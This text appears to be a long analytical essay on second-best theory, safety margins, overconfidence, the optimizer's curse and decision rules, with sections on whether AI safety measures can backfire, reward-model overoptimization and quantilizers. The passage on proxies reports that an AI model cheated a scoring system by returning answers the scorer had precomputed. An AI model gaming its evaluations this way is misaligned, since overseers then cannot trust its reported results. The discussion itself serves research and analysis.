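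Lancaster illustrated this with three industries, as Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. One was competitive, another was a monopoly that nobody could change, and the government regulated the third. The usual rule would set the regulated industry's price equal to the cost of making one more unit, but Lancaster found that the best price was higher. The proof was first printed with errors, and both economists later reprinted a corrected version.

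According to *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015), the theorem's practical lesson is that once one condition fails, people can't know in advance whether meeting another would help, so they have to study the particular case. The theorem doesn't imply that partial improvements usually do harm.

### Valleys on the way to an ideal

Political philosophers have applied the same idea to ideal societies. David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of assuming that an option must be better because it is closer to the ideal. Amartya Sen gives the example of a person who likes red wine best and white wine second, but dislikes a mixture of the two. The mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is, but the person likes it least of the three.

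Gaus (2018) compares the search for an ideal society to a journey through mountains, where height represents justice and horizontal distance represents how much a society's arrangements differ from the ideal ones. In a rugged landscape with many peaks and valleys, a society may have to become less just for a while to get closer to the highest peak. People then have to choose between making fairly certain improvements nearby and pursuing an ideal they are much less sure about. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" in a passage that appears in the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017).

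Suppose a society is worth 0.5, the ideal is worth 1, and the valley between them is worth 0.2. Suppose also that a society that sets out for the ideal either reaches it or gets stuck in the valley. Setting out is then worthwhile only if the chance of reaching the ideal is above 37.5%. Counting the years spent in the valley would raise that threshold. The society also has to judge its chance from a distance, and it may find on arrival that the ideal is worth less than it seemed.

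The theorem applies less widely than many philosophers assume. Wiens imagines a society whose value is freedom × equality × security, with a limit on how much of all three it can have. If equality and security become harder to provide, the society should have less of both. If equality can't rise above a certain level, the society should make up for it with more security. Neither change calls for a surprising departure from the ideal. The theorem applies when an obstacle prevents the ideal balance between two of the goods, because the ideal balance between other pairs may then no longer be best.

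Wiens's numbers illustrate that last point less well than he suggests. In his example, both ideal balances reduce to the same equation, so a society that breaks one also breaks the other and can't choose whether to keep it. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

### When small steps are safe

Many problems are smooth enough for people to improve things one step at a time. Schwarz's blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* gives conditions under which getting closer to the ideal helps. People have to measure closeness by the things they ultimately value, more of each thing has to be better, and each has to add to the total value independently of the others. The best achievable outcome is then the one closest to the ideal. Competition and pollution taxes don't meet these conditions, because people value them mainly for their effects, and the effect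 of one depends on the other.

The product model of humanity's future passes a similar test if every factor is positive, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so raising any factor always helps. The model fails the test if one factor is negative, as in the earlier example of badly treated digital beings. In this model, small steps are safe once people remove anything that turns extra power or efficiency into extra harm.

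People may also know too little to improve on the simple rules. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in many cases where people can reach neither the full ideal nor the true second best. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) disputes this and stresses that a policy's effect varies with its context.

The market example gives both of them some support. Suppose a government doesn't know whether each unit does 4 worth of harm or 4 worth of good to bystanders, and thinks the two equally likely. Average welfare is then 32 under competition and 24 under monopoly, so the government should follow the textbook and introduce competition. If it learns that the side effect is pollution, it should keep the monopoly until it can also tax the pollution.

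### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can do harm even if it works as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls. It's better to refuse, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her.

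Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

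It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

According to the fourth premise, people should let a smaller disaster happen to avoid a larger one, which some moral theories forbid. Cappelen and colleagues consider it "a bit desperate" to reject the argument on those grounds, and they focus on three other replies.

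### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists reject the first premise. They think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so a serious failure may never happen. They must show more than that safety measures make disasters rarer, because making disasters rarer also delays them until AI is more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve fast enough. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety measure depends on people, rules and devices that sometimes fail. The second is the perfection barrier. A bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye is harder again by a similar factor, whereas doing damage takes no precision. The third is fluctuation. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, danger will sometimes outpace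 safety, and a late lapse will be worse than an early one.

The darts comparison may exaggerate how quickly it gets harder to come closer to perfection. If a player aims at the centre and their throws scatter around it in a bell curve, shrinking the central region to a tenth of its area makes a hit at most ten times less likely. To hit the smaller region as often as the larger one, the player needs a spread about 3.2 times smaller.

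The shape of the tails matters more when failures are rare. With normal errors, cutting the chance of crossing an edge from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 requires widening the margin from 2.3 spreads to 3.7. With the heavy-tailed errors used earlier, it requires widening the margin from 4.5 spreads to 22. The perfection barrier is therefore most plausible where extreme errors are fairly common or developers have no room for a wider margin.

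People who favour mitigation accept that a failure will happen but try to make it less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation also has to pass through the bottlenecks, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They compare undoing harm to cancelling the ripple from a stone already thrown into a pond. Mitigation might also make the date of the first failure less predictable, which can raise the expected damage. If damage starts at 1 unit in year one and doubles every year, a failure that is certain to come in year three does 4 units of damage. An equal chance of a failure in year one or year five does 8.5 units on average, although the average date is the same.

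They also concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea overall. The handles would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Many real safety measures may work the same way.

Holists consider more than the first failure. Some hope that people will learn from it, and others think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a catastrophe. A third holist argument uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, because it hits the town instead, but people should obviously still save the village.

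Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits of AI are speculative and that later disasters aren't certain. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Making AI look safe could also attract investment and bring the final disaster closer.

### The climb in numbers

Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 worth of damage, and the figure doubles each year to 16 in the fifth year. After that the danger ends, perhaps because people have learned to build systems that don't fail. Only the first failure counts. If p is the chance of failure in each year that begins without one, the expected damage is

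p × [1 + 2(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)² + 8(1 − p)³ + 16(1 − p)⁴].

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of a failure within five years | Average damage if one happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 83% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 41% | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 6.1 | 0.3 |

As the yearly chance of failure falls, expected damage rises until the chance reaches about 27%, and then drops. Small improvements to a very unsafe system mostly delay the failure, while large ones may prevent it. Someone who starts at 70% has to get below about 6.4% to have less expected damage than at the start. If damage grew by only 20% a year, getting below about 30% would be enough.

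Safety measures that also limit the damage are much easier to justify. Going from 70% to 60% raises expected damage by a quarter, so a measure that causes this drop is still worthwhile if it makes each failure more than 20% less harmful.

The model also supports the worry about fluctuation. Suppose the yearly chance is 1% except in one bad year, when it is 30%. If the bad year is equally likely to be any of the five, expected damage rises from 0.3 to about 2.0, more than at a steady 70%. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that the bad year is the last one.

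### How long the danger lasts

How long the danger lasts makes a large difference. If it lasts ten years instead of five and damage keeps doubling, someone who starts at 70% has to get below about 0.17% a year to reduce expected damage. If the danger never ends, expected damage is p/(2p − 1) for any yearly chance p above 50%, which gives 1.75 at 70% and 3 at 60%. It is infinite at any nonzero chance of 50% or less. Lowering the yearly chance without reaching zero therefore either increases expected damage or leaves it infinite.

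This version also assumes damage has no upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum, the argument applies only until a failure could do that much damage. Suppose damage stops growing at 16 but the danger never ends. Expected damage is 1.7 when the yearly chance of failure is 70% and 15.5 when it is 1%, so greater safety still increases expected damage. But at 1%, the first failure comes after about a century on average. If each year before the failure is worth more than about 0.14, the extra years make up for the larger disaster.

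It isn't clear that five years is more realistic than a much longer period. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a reply to critics of a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider alignment failures over thousands of years. But if people expect to solve the problem soon, surviving a few more years is what they need.

### What happens after the first failure

The model, like the argument, includes only the first failure. If development continues after a failure, people suffer the later ones too, and expected damage over the five years is p × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), or 31p. Every improvement in safety reduces that damage, which is why people should save the village.

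An early failure protects people only if it makes them stop development. Suppose each failure has some chance of ending the danger, and development otherwise continues as before. If that chance is below about 27%, every improvement in safety helps. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 70%, a small improvement hurts only if each failure has more than about a 39% chance of ending the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that if their claim holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. This assumes that each fall sends the climber back to the ground. If each failure likewise returned AI to its original power, total damage over five years would be about 5 for any yearly chance of failure from 40% to 100%, and lower if the chance were under 40%. Small reductions in the chance of failure would then do almost no harm, and large ones would still help.

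There is little evidence about how people would react to a failure that killed 10,000. Small failures don't seem to stop development for long. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026, for example, was temporary. A catastrophe could produce a much stronger reaction, but nobody can rely on that.

### Tomasik's curve

Tomasik describes a similar hump on Reducing Suffering, but for a different reason. In his account, the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. An AI built with no alignment research wouldn't pursue anything like human values, so there would be almost no risk of a near miss, and one built with perfect research would pursue exactly the right values. He compares this to the Laffer curve, where a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between.

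Suppose developers have to point an AI towards human values and then get five details right, with the same chance, a, of succeeding at each step. The probability of a near miss, where they get the general direction right but at least one detail wrong, is a(1 − a⁵). This is 48% when a is 0.5, peaks at 58% when a is about 0.7, and falls to 37% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.99. With only one detail to get right, the peak would be at 0.5, so the more details there are, the better developers have to be before further improvement makes near misses rarer.

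Tomasik warns that the curve covers only near misses. In this example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the chance of a near miss by ten percentage points, but it also increases the chance of complete success by ten points, from 2% to 12%. If a wide miss is worth 0, the improvement is worthwhile as long as a near miss is no worse than success is good. It's not worthwhile for someone who thinks a near miss is several times as bad as success is good, as a person who gives suffering much more weight than happiness might.

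The two humps can peak at different points. In the climbing argument, safety measures do harm by delaying a failure until AI is more powerful, whereas in Tomasik's, alignment research does harm by changing what a failed system tries to do. A better alarm might delay failures without bringing an AI's goals any closer to human values, so it could matter a great deal to the climbing argument without affecting the risk of near misses.

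### Which side of the peak

On the climb, preventing a failure this year reduces expected damage only if that failure would do more damage than the later failures expected if it is prevented. In the five-year model with a 30% yearly chance of failure, a first-year failure does 1 unit of damage, but preventing it leads to an expected 4.3 units later. Preventing a failure in just one of the first three years increases expected damage. Preventing one in the fourth year reduces it, because a failure then does 8 units of damage and the expected damage in the final year is only 4.8. Preventing a failure in the final year always helps.

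To make this comparison for a real technology, people would need to know how quickly the damage from failures is growing, whether past failures have led developers to stop, and when the danger is likely to end. A decline in accidents isn't enough to show that a system is becoming safe, because accidents could also decline before a larger failure. It would be more informative if failures became both rarer and less harmful even as the systems became more powerful.

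Researchers could study near misses by looking at how systems fail. Some failed systems pursue something unrelated to what their developers wanted, and others pursue a slightly wrong version of it. If more alignment work mostly moves systems from the first group to the second, developers are still on the rising side of Tomasik's curve. If it mostly corrects slightly wrong systems, they are past the peak. This evidence could mislead because weak systems may fail differently from powerful ones.

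Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can do more good by changing the kind of research than by changing the total amount. They can study how to avoid near misses, for example by developing Yudkowsky's separation principle. This could lower the peak and would be useful on either side of it.

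## How well the size of the error can be known

Every calculated safety margin depends on an estimate of the spread, and the examples so far have supplied one. People who have to estimate their own accuracy can be badly wrong.

The table uses the aim-point model with a miss cost of 9 and a true spread of 0.1. It shows the results for developers who each believe the spread has a different value and choose the best aim for that value.

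| Believed spread | Aim | True chance of crossing the edge | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 6.9% | 0.15 |
| 0.075 | 0.79 | 1.7% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.33% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | Almost none | 0.51 |

A developer who thinks the spread is half its true size loses about three times as much as one who thinks it is twice its true size. An error of 25% does little harm. So the estimate doesn't have to be exact, but whether people tend to be too optimistic matters a great deal.

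### Tennis serves

Sports and simple laboratory tasks are useful to study because researchers can measure how widely attempts scatter and work out the best aim. A tennis serve that lands near the edge of the service box is harder to return, but aiming there produces more faults. The server gets another try after a first fault but loses the point after a second.

Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, tested eight players from a university team. Each player chose the best spots to aim for, in his view, on four kinds of serve, and these were marked with tape. The players then hit 567 serves with damp balls, which left a mark where they bounced. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to where each player's serves landed, starting from the assumption that a typical spread would be about 1.5 metres in depth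 and 1 metre sideways. They combined this with estimates of how often a serve to each spot wins the point to calculate where each player should aim.

There were 64 comparisons, covering eight players, four kinds of serve, and first and second serves. In 61 of them, the player's chosen spot was closer to the line than the best aim. But in 56, the middle of the scatter of serves was further from the line than the chosen spot was, and it clearly differed from the best aim in only 17.

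The players' correction was less complete on second serves, where a miss loses the point. Where the best aim was inside the tape, it was on average 0.40 metres inside for first serves and 0.85 metres for second serves. Where the players' serves centred inside the tape, they averaged 0.37 metres inside for first serves and 0.56 metres for second serves. All the players had said they would aim at the same spots on both serves.

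Sandholtz and colleagues suggest that some players may have chosen ambitious spots to impress the assistant coach who was watching. Skilled players may also rely on knowledge of their own accuracy that they can't put into words. The record of where the balls landed was a better guide to the players' accuracy than what they said. The evidence on second serves is thin, with about five per player at each target, and the estimates of which serves win points came from professional matches.

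The calculations also show that the best target depends heavily on the penalty for a miss. For three players, the best target for a first serve down the middle was occasionally just beyond the line, because the penalty for a first fault is so small. The best target for a second serve was always further inside the box, usually about twice as far from the line.

In a wider study of tennis shots, *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis*, Chan, Fearing and colleagues (2021) simulated players with different amounts of error and also found that the best targets moved towards the middle of the court as the error grew. A player with average accuracy who chose the best target for just one or two shots gained roughly as much as one who hit every shot perfectly at the usual targets.

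### One number may not be enough

Darts players who overrate themselves can score lower than players who throw at random. The Conversation reports Tibshirani's finding that a poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points a throw, compared with 12.8 for throwing at random. Tibshirani advises players with an accuracy of about 60 millimetres to aim a little below and to the left of the centre.

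Players need to know their spread to apply such advice. Tibshirani and colleagues offered an online tool that estimated it from the scores of about 50 throws at the bullseye. If a player measured where 50 darts landed, and the scatter followed the same bell curve in every direction, the estimate would usually be within about 14% of the truth. The tool would need more throws to be as accurate, because scores contain less information than positions.

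A single figure for the size of the error can also hide a difference between sideways and vertical spread that affects the best aim. Füllgraf and Gemmer found that a darts player whose sideways spread is twice the vertical one should stop aiming at the triple 20 once the vertical spread passes 0.9 cm. A player whose vertical spread is larger can keep aiming there until the sideways spread reaches 1.8 cm.

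Accuracy varies between targets too. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) gives the example of a player who hits the triple 20 with 45.3% of attempts and the triple 17 with 30.2%. The average of 37.75% understates the player's skill, because the triple 20 matters far more in a match. A developer's average may instead overstate their accuracy on an unfamiliar task, because it comes mostly from familiar ones.

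### Good results without good knowledge

In 2003 Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to touch a screen quickly, aiming for a green circle that earned 100 points. A red circle that cost 100 or 500 points partly overlapped it. Aiming at the middle of the green circle led to too many penalties, and aiming too far from the red one led to too many touches that scored nothing. People moved their aim away from the penalty by sensible amounts, and earned between 92% and 107% of what the best aim would earn on average. (Luck can take a score above 100%.)

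Later studies produced similar results. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults' aim points were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones for their own accuracy. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* found that people also shifted their aim away from a penalty when their accuracy was changing during the task.

High earnings in an aiming task don't prove that people know how accurate they are, because a seriously mistaken picture of the error can go unnoticed when penalties are small and the choice of aims is wide. In *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) simulated someone who wrongly believed that their touches were spread evenly over a disc, with none landing outside it. This person would still earn 97% of the maximum in the 2003 experiment, because the mistake moved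 their aim by less than a millimetre on average.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well people know their own scatter. After long practice at hitting a target, 18 people repeatedly chose whether a rectangle or a circle would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Almost nobody's choices reflected this. Eight of the 18 appeared to compare only the areas of the shapes, which amounts to greatly overestimating their own scatter. The other ten judged the size of their scatter roughly correctly but got its shape wrong.

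These results don't carry over directly to decisions where a miss would be disastrous, because the people in these experiments got hundreds of tries, saw the result each time and could lose only points or a little money. Even in laboratory tasks, people can perform worse when errors on one side are penalized more than errors on the other, as *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports for decisions about when to move. People also seem to handle risk differently when they think about it in numbers. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory*, compared pointing tasks with equivalent choices about money, in which people often misjudge probabilities.

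### Confidence in estimates

Overconfidence is common when people estimate facts instead of making movements. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, researchers penalized errors in one direction more heavily, then measured how far people moved their estimates the other way. For example, if an overestimate is penalized three times as much as an underestimate, the best estimate has only a 25% chance of being too high. People moved their estimates in the right direction but left too small a safety margin, given how little they knew.

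Soll, Palley and their co-authors found a reason for this in three experiments. People had a fairly good idea of how widely results vary, but left out their own uncertainty about where the middle of the range was. They knew they were unsure of the middle, but didn't know how to allow for it.

The same omission would make crossing the edge much more likely in the aim-point model. In the earlier example where the position of the edge is also uncertain, a developer who considers only the scatter of results will cross it about once in 37 attempts instead of once in 300.

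*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. These experts were also overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to expecting things that didn't happen. Friedman thinks these faults can be corrected, which would make training a cheap way to improve decisions about risk.

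Physics offers a stricter test, because scientists publish their uncertainty with each measurement and others can check it against later, usually better measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the published figures consistently understated the errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%. In seven smaller groups of measurements, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

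If errors follow a bell curve, a share of 7% means the true spread was about 1.3 times the published one, 14% means it was 1.6 times, and 57% means it was about four times. Heavy tails could also produce these shares.

Small probabilities can change greatly if the spread of errors is 1.6 times as large as expected. A margin that should give a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would then give a chance of roughly 1 in 260. Particle physicists protect themselves by requiring very strong evidence. *Not Normal* (2016) describes their convention of taking a discovery seriously only if chance would produce the result less often than an error of five standard deviations, which is about 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve. This leaves room for mistakes in the estimated uncertainty as well as for bad luck.

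### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of a small probability can differ widely, as NASA's did for the Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

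By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of the risk had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. Someone who began 99.9% sure of the managers' estimate and 0.1% sure of the engineers' should have ended up over 99% sure of the engineers'.

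The space shuttle's record before the Challenger accident could not have settled whether the chance of losing a flight was 1 in 100 or, as managers claimed, 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the chance of a loss was 1 in 100, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. Those 24 flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. People with strong reasons to keep going can easily mistake a short record of success for proof of safety.

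The Shuttle's full record of two losses in 135 flights is compatible with a constant risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 per flight. The risk also changed as NASA modified the Shuttle. For disasters this rare, an organisation has to rely on tests of parts, on less serious failures and on engineers' knowledge of how the machine works, because measuring the rate directly would take more disasters than it could accept.

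In the aim-point model, the two estimates are closer than they look. With normal errors, a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the edge corresponds to a margin of 4.3 spreads, and a 1 in 100 chance to a margin of 2.3. If the managers had underestimated the spread by a little under half, their estimate of the chance would have been too low by a factor of 1,000.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) describes how choosing carefully among many options can create overconfidence even when every estimate is unbiased.

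Suppose a developer compares 100 designs that are all equally good. The developer's estimate of each one is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one unit. The errors average out to zero, but the developer picks the design with the highest estimate, and that estimate is on average about 2.5 units too high.

A wider search makes the chosen design's estimate less reliable, as the next table shows. The heavy-tailed errors come from the same t distribution as before, with a scale of one unit.

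| Equally good designs compared | Average overestimate of the winner, normal errors | Average overestimate, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 140 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the developer knew beforehand. Let m be the average value of designs of this kind, t the spread of their true values, e the spread of the errors and x the estimate. If both spreads follow a bell curve, the corrected value is

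m + (x − m) × t²/(t² + e²).

When the designs are equally good, t is 0 and every corrected estimate equals m. When t and e are both 1 and m is 0, the correction halves every estimate. The best-looking of 100 designs then has an estimate of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. It is still a good choice, and a developer who uses the corrected estimate has no reason to expect disappointment.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes how much the developer expects but not which design ranks first. It can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose m is 0 and t is 1. An ambitious design has an estimate of 3 with an error spread of 2, and a familiar one has an estimate of 2 with an error spread of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the familiar design is better. People usually know less about an ambitious, untried plan, so the correction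 will often favour the wider target.

The remedy depends on m, t and e, which may be hard to estimate for something new. If the developer wrongly assumes that the ambitious design's error spread is also 0.5, the design's corrected value is 2.4 and it wins again.

The curse also affects estimates of accuracy. Suppose the developer tests ten designs ten times each and chooses the one whose results vary least. If all ten have a true spread of 0.1, the chosen design's measured spread will typically be about 0.064. With a miss cost of 9, the developer will then aim at 0.82 instead of 0.73. This raises the chance of crossing the edge to 3.3%, about ten times what it should be, and lowers the expected value from 0.70 to 0.49. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen design again and estimating its spread from the new results alone.

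When errors are heavy-tailed, designs with very high estimates can be worse on average than designs with moderately high ones. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and errors follow the t distribution. Designs with an estimate of 3 have an average true value of about 1.0, but designs with an estimate of 10 average only about 0.4. A true value near 10 is almost impossible, so nearly all of that estimate must be error, and a developer can learn little about the design from it. A developer who always picks the highest estimate would do better to ignore the most extreme ones.

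### Optimising a proxy

In these examples, the errors are random and the developer's search only picks out the lucky ones. A proxy can also have errors that a search actively finds. For example, a school that wants educated pupils and rewards teachers for test scores will at first get better teaching, then more coaching for the test.

Developers of language models have the same problem when they train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's ratings in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models to imitate those ratings, then used one of the smaller models as the proxy.

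One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true score with the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers. More precisely, d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and for this method it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β) and disappears when d is twice that. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

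According to the formula, most of the benefit comes early. If the peak is at the best of 100 answers, the best of ten gives 86% of the largest possible gain, and the best of 1,000 gives 92%. If the formula still held that far out, the best of about five million would be no better than an ordinary answer. A developer who isn't sure where the peak is can therefore stop early and lose little. Overshooting also did limited harm in this experiment, because a bad answer was only a bad piece of text.

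Newer results support this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that selecting the highest-rated answer eventually goes wrong as the number of answers grows, and proposed a more cautious rule that doesn't get worse with more answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. When it had to write a faster program, for example, it found the answer that the scoring system had already worked out and returned that. The model could read the scoring code on the research tasks, so a capable system may find a proxy's faults much faster when it can see how the proxy works.

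These experiments partly answer whether aiming harder helps. More effort spent on accuracy reduces the error, as practice does for a darts player, but searching harder for the option with the highest score can increase it unless the scoring also improves.

### Quantilizers

One response is to limit how hard a system optimises. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a system that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that competent people would suggest. It ranks them by estimated value and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts any plan above a fixed standard, so it could still pick the strangest and most dangerous one every time.

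Picking at random makes it possible to limit the harm without knowing what form it might take. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

If one in a million trusted plans would cause a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each time it chooses a plan. This limit holds even if every catastrophic plan has a high estimate. A system that always picks the plan with the highest estimate might choose a catastrophic one every time.

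Suppose one trusted plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, and a catastrophe loses 100 units of value. Otherwise, true values and errors both have a spread of 1, as in the example where the correction halves every estimate. The table shows the expected value if all the catastrophic plans rank near the top.

| Fraction q | Gain from choosing better plans | Largest expected cost of catastrophe | Worst-case expected value |
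|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.14 |
| 4% | 1.52 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 10.00 | −7.62 |

The best fraction here is about 4%. Making the selection 40 times stricter adds less than one unit of ordinary value but up to ten units of expected harm.

The method works only if the trusted distribution is safe enough. If one plan in 100 would be catastrophic, the bound is useless when q is 1%, because it allows a catastrophe every time. Developers would probably also have to train a model to imitate people's plans, and a small fault in the imitation could add dangerous plans that no person would suggest. With q at 1%, a fault that affects one plan in 10,000 could affect one choice in 100.

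Repeated use weakens the bound further. If a harm requires two particular steps in a row and the system quantilizes each step separately, the pair can become up to 1/q² times as likely, which is 10,000 times when q is 1%. Developers could quantilize whole plans instead, but they would then need a trusted distribution of such plans.

A quantilizer can also be too conservative to be useful. If only one trusted plan in a million would reach a near-best outcome, a system that picks from the top 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 tries. Lowering q to one in a million could make that choice much more likely, but it would also raise the limit on harm by a factor of 10,000. The method therefore works best for improving on things that people already do fairly well. Someone trying something entirely new has few trusted plans to choose from and no record from which to estimate how often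 they fail.

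## Whether expected value is the right rule when a miss is ruinous

Even a developer who knew the probability of every outcome would need a rule for combining those probabilities with the value of each outcome. The calculations so far rank options by expected value, which counts a miss as its probability times the loss it would cause. Other rules give the worst outcomes extra weight and often lead to a different choice.

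### Four rules for one choice

Suppose the miss cost in the worked example is 3, and any developer accurate enough to hit the narrow target would also hit the wide one. That leaves three cases.

| Option | Could hit either target (60%) | Could hit only the wide one (30%) | Would miss both (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Wide target | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| No attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

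To maximize expected value, the developer should choose the wide target, which scores 0.15, compared with 0 for no attempt and −0.6 for the narrow target.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −3 for either target and 0 for no attempt, so under this rule the developer should not try.

Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best option in the same case. The best available values in the three cases are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the regrets are 0, 3.5 and 3 for the narrow target; 0.5, 0 and 3 for the wide target; and 1, 0.5 and 0 for no attempt. The largest regrets are 3.5, 3 and 1 respectively, so making no attempt is again the choice.

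The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the chance of getting at least that improvement, and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², improvements that might not happen count for less:

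- Narrow target: −3 + 0.6² × 4 = −1.56
- Wide target: −3 + 0.9² × 3.5 = −0.165
- No attempt: 0

With this attitude to risk, the developer should not make an attempt. The next table shows how the choice under each rule depends on the miss cost.

| Rule | Narrow target | Wide target | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | L below 0.5 | L from 0.5 to 4.5 | L above 4.5 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Never | L below 2.1 | L above 2.1 |
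| Minimax regret | Never | L below 1 | L above 1 |
| Maximin | Never | Never | Any L above 0 |

### The case for expected value

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some scale, which economists call utility. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Third, if they rank B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth condition, called independence, is that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the gambles are otherwise identical.

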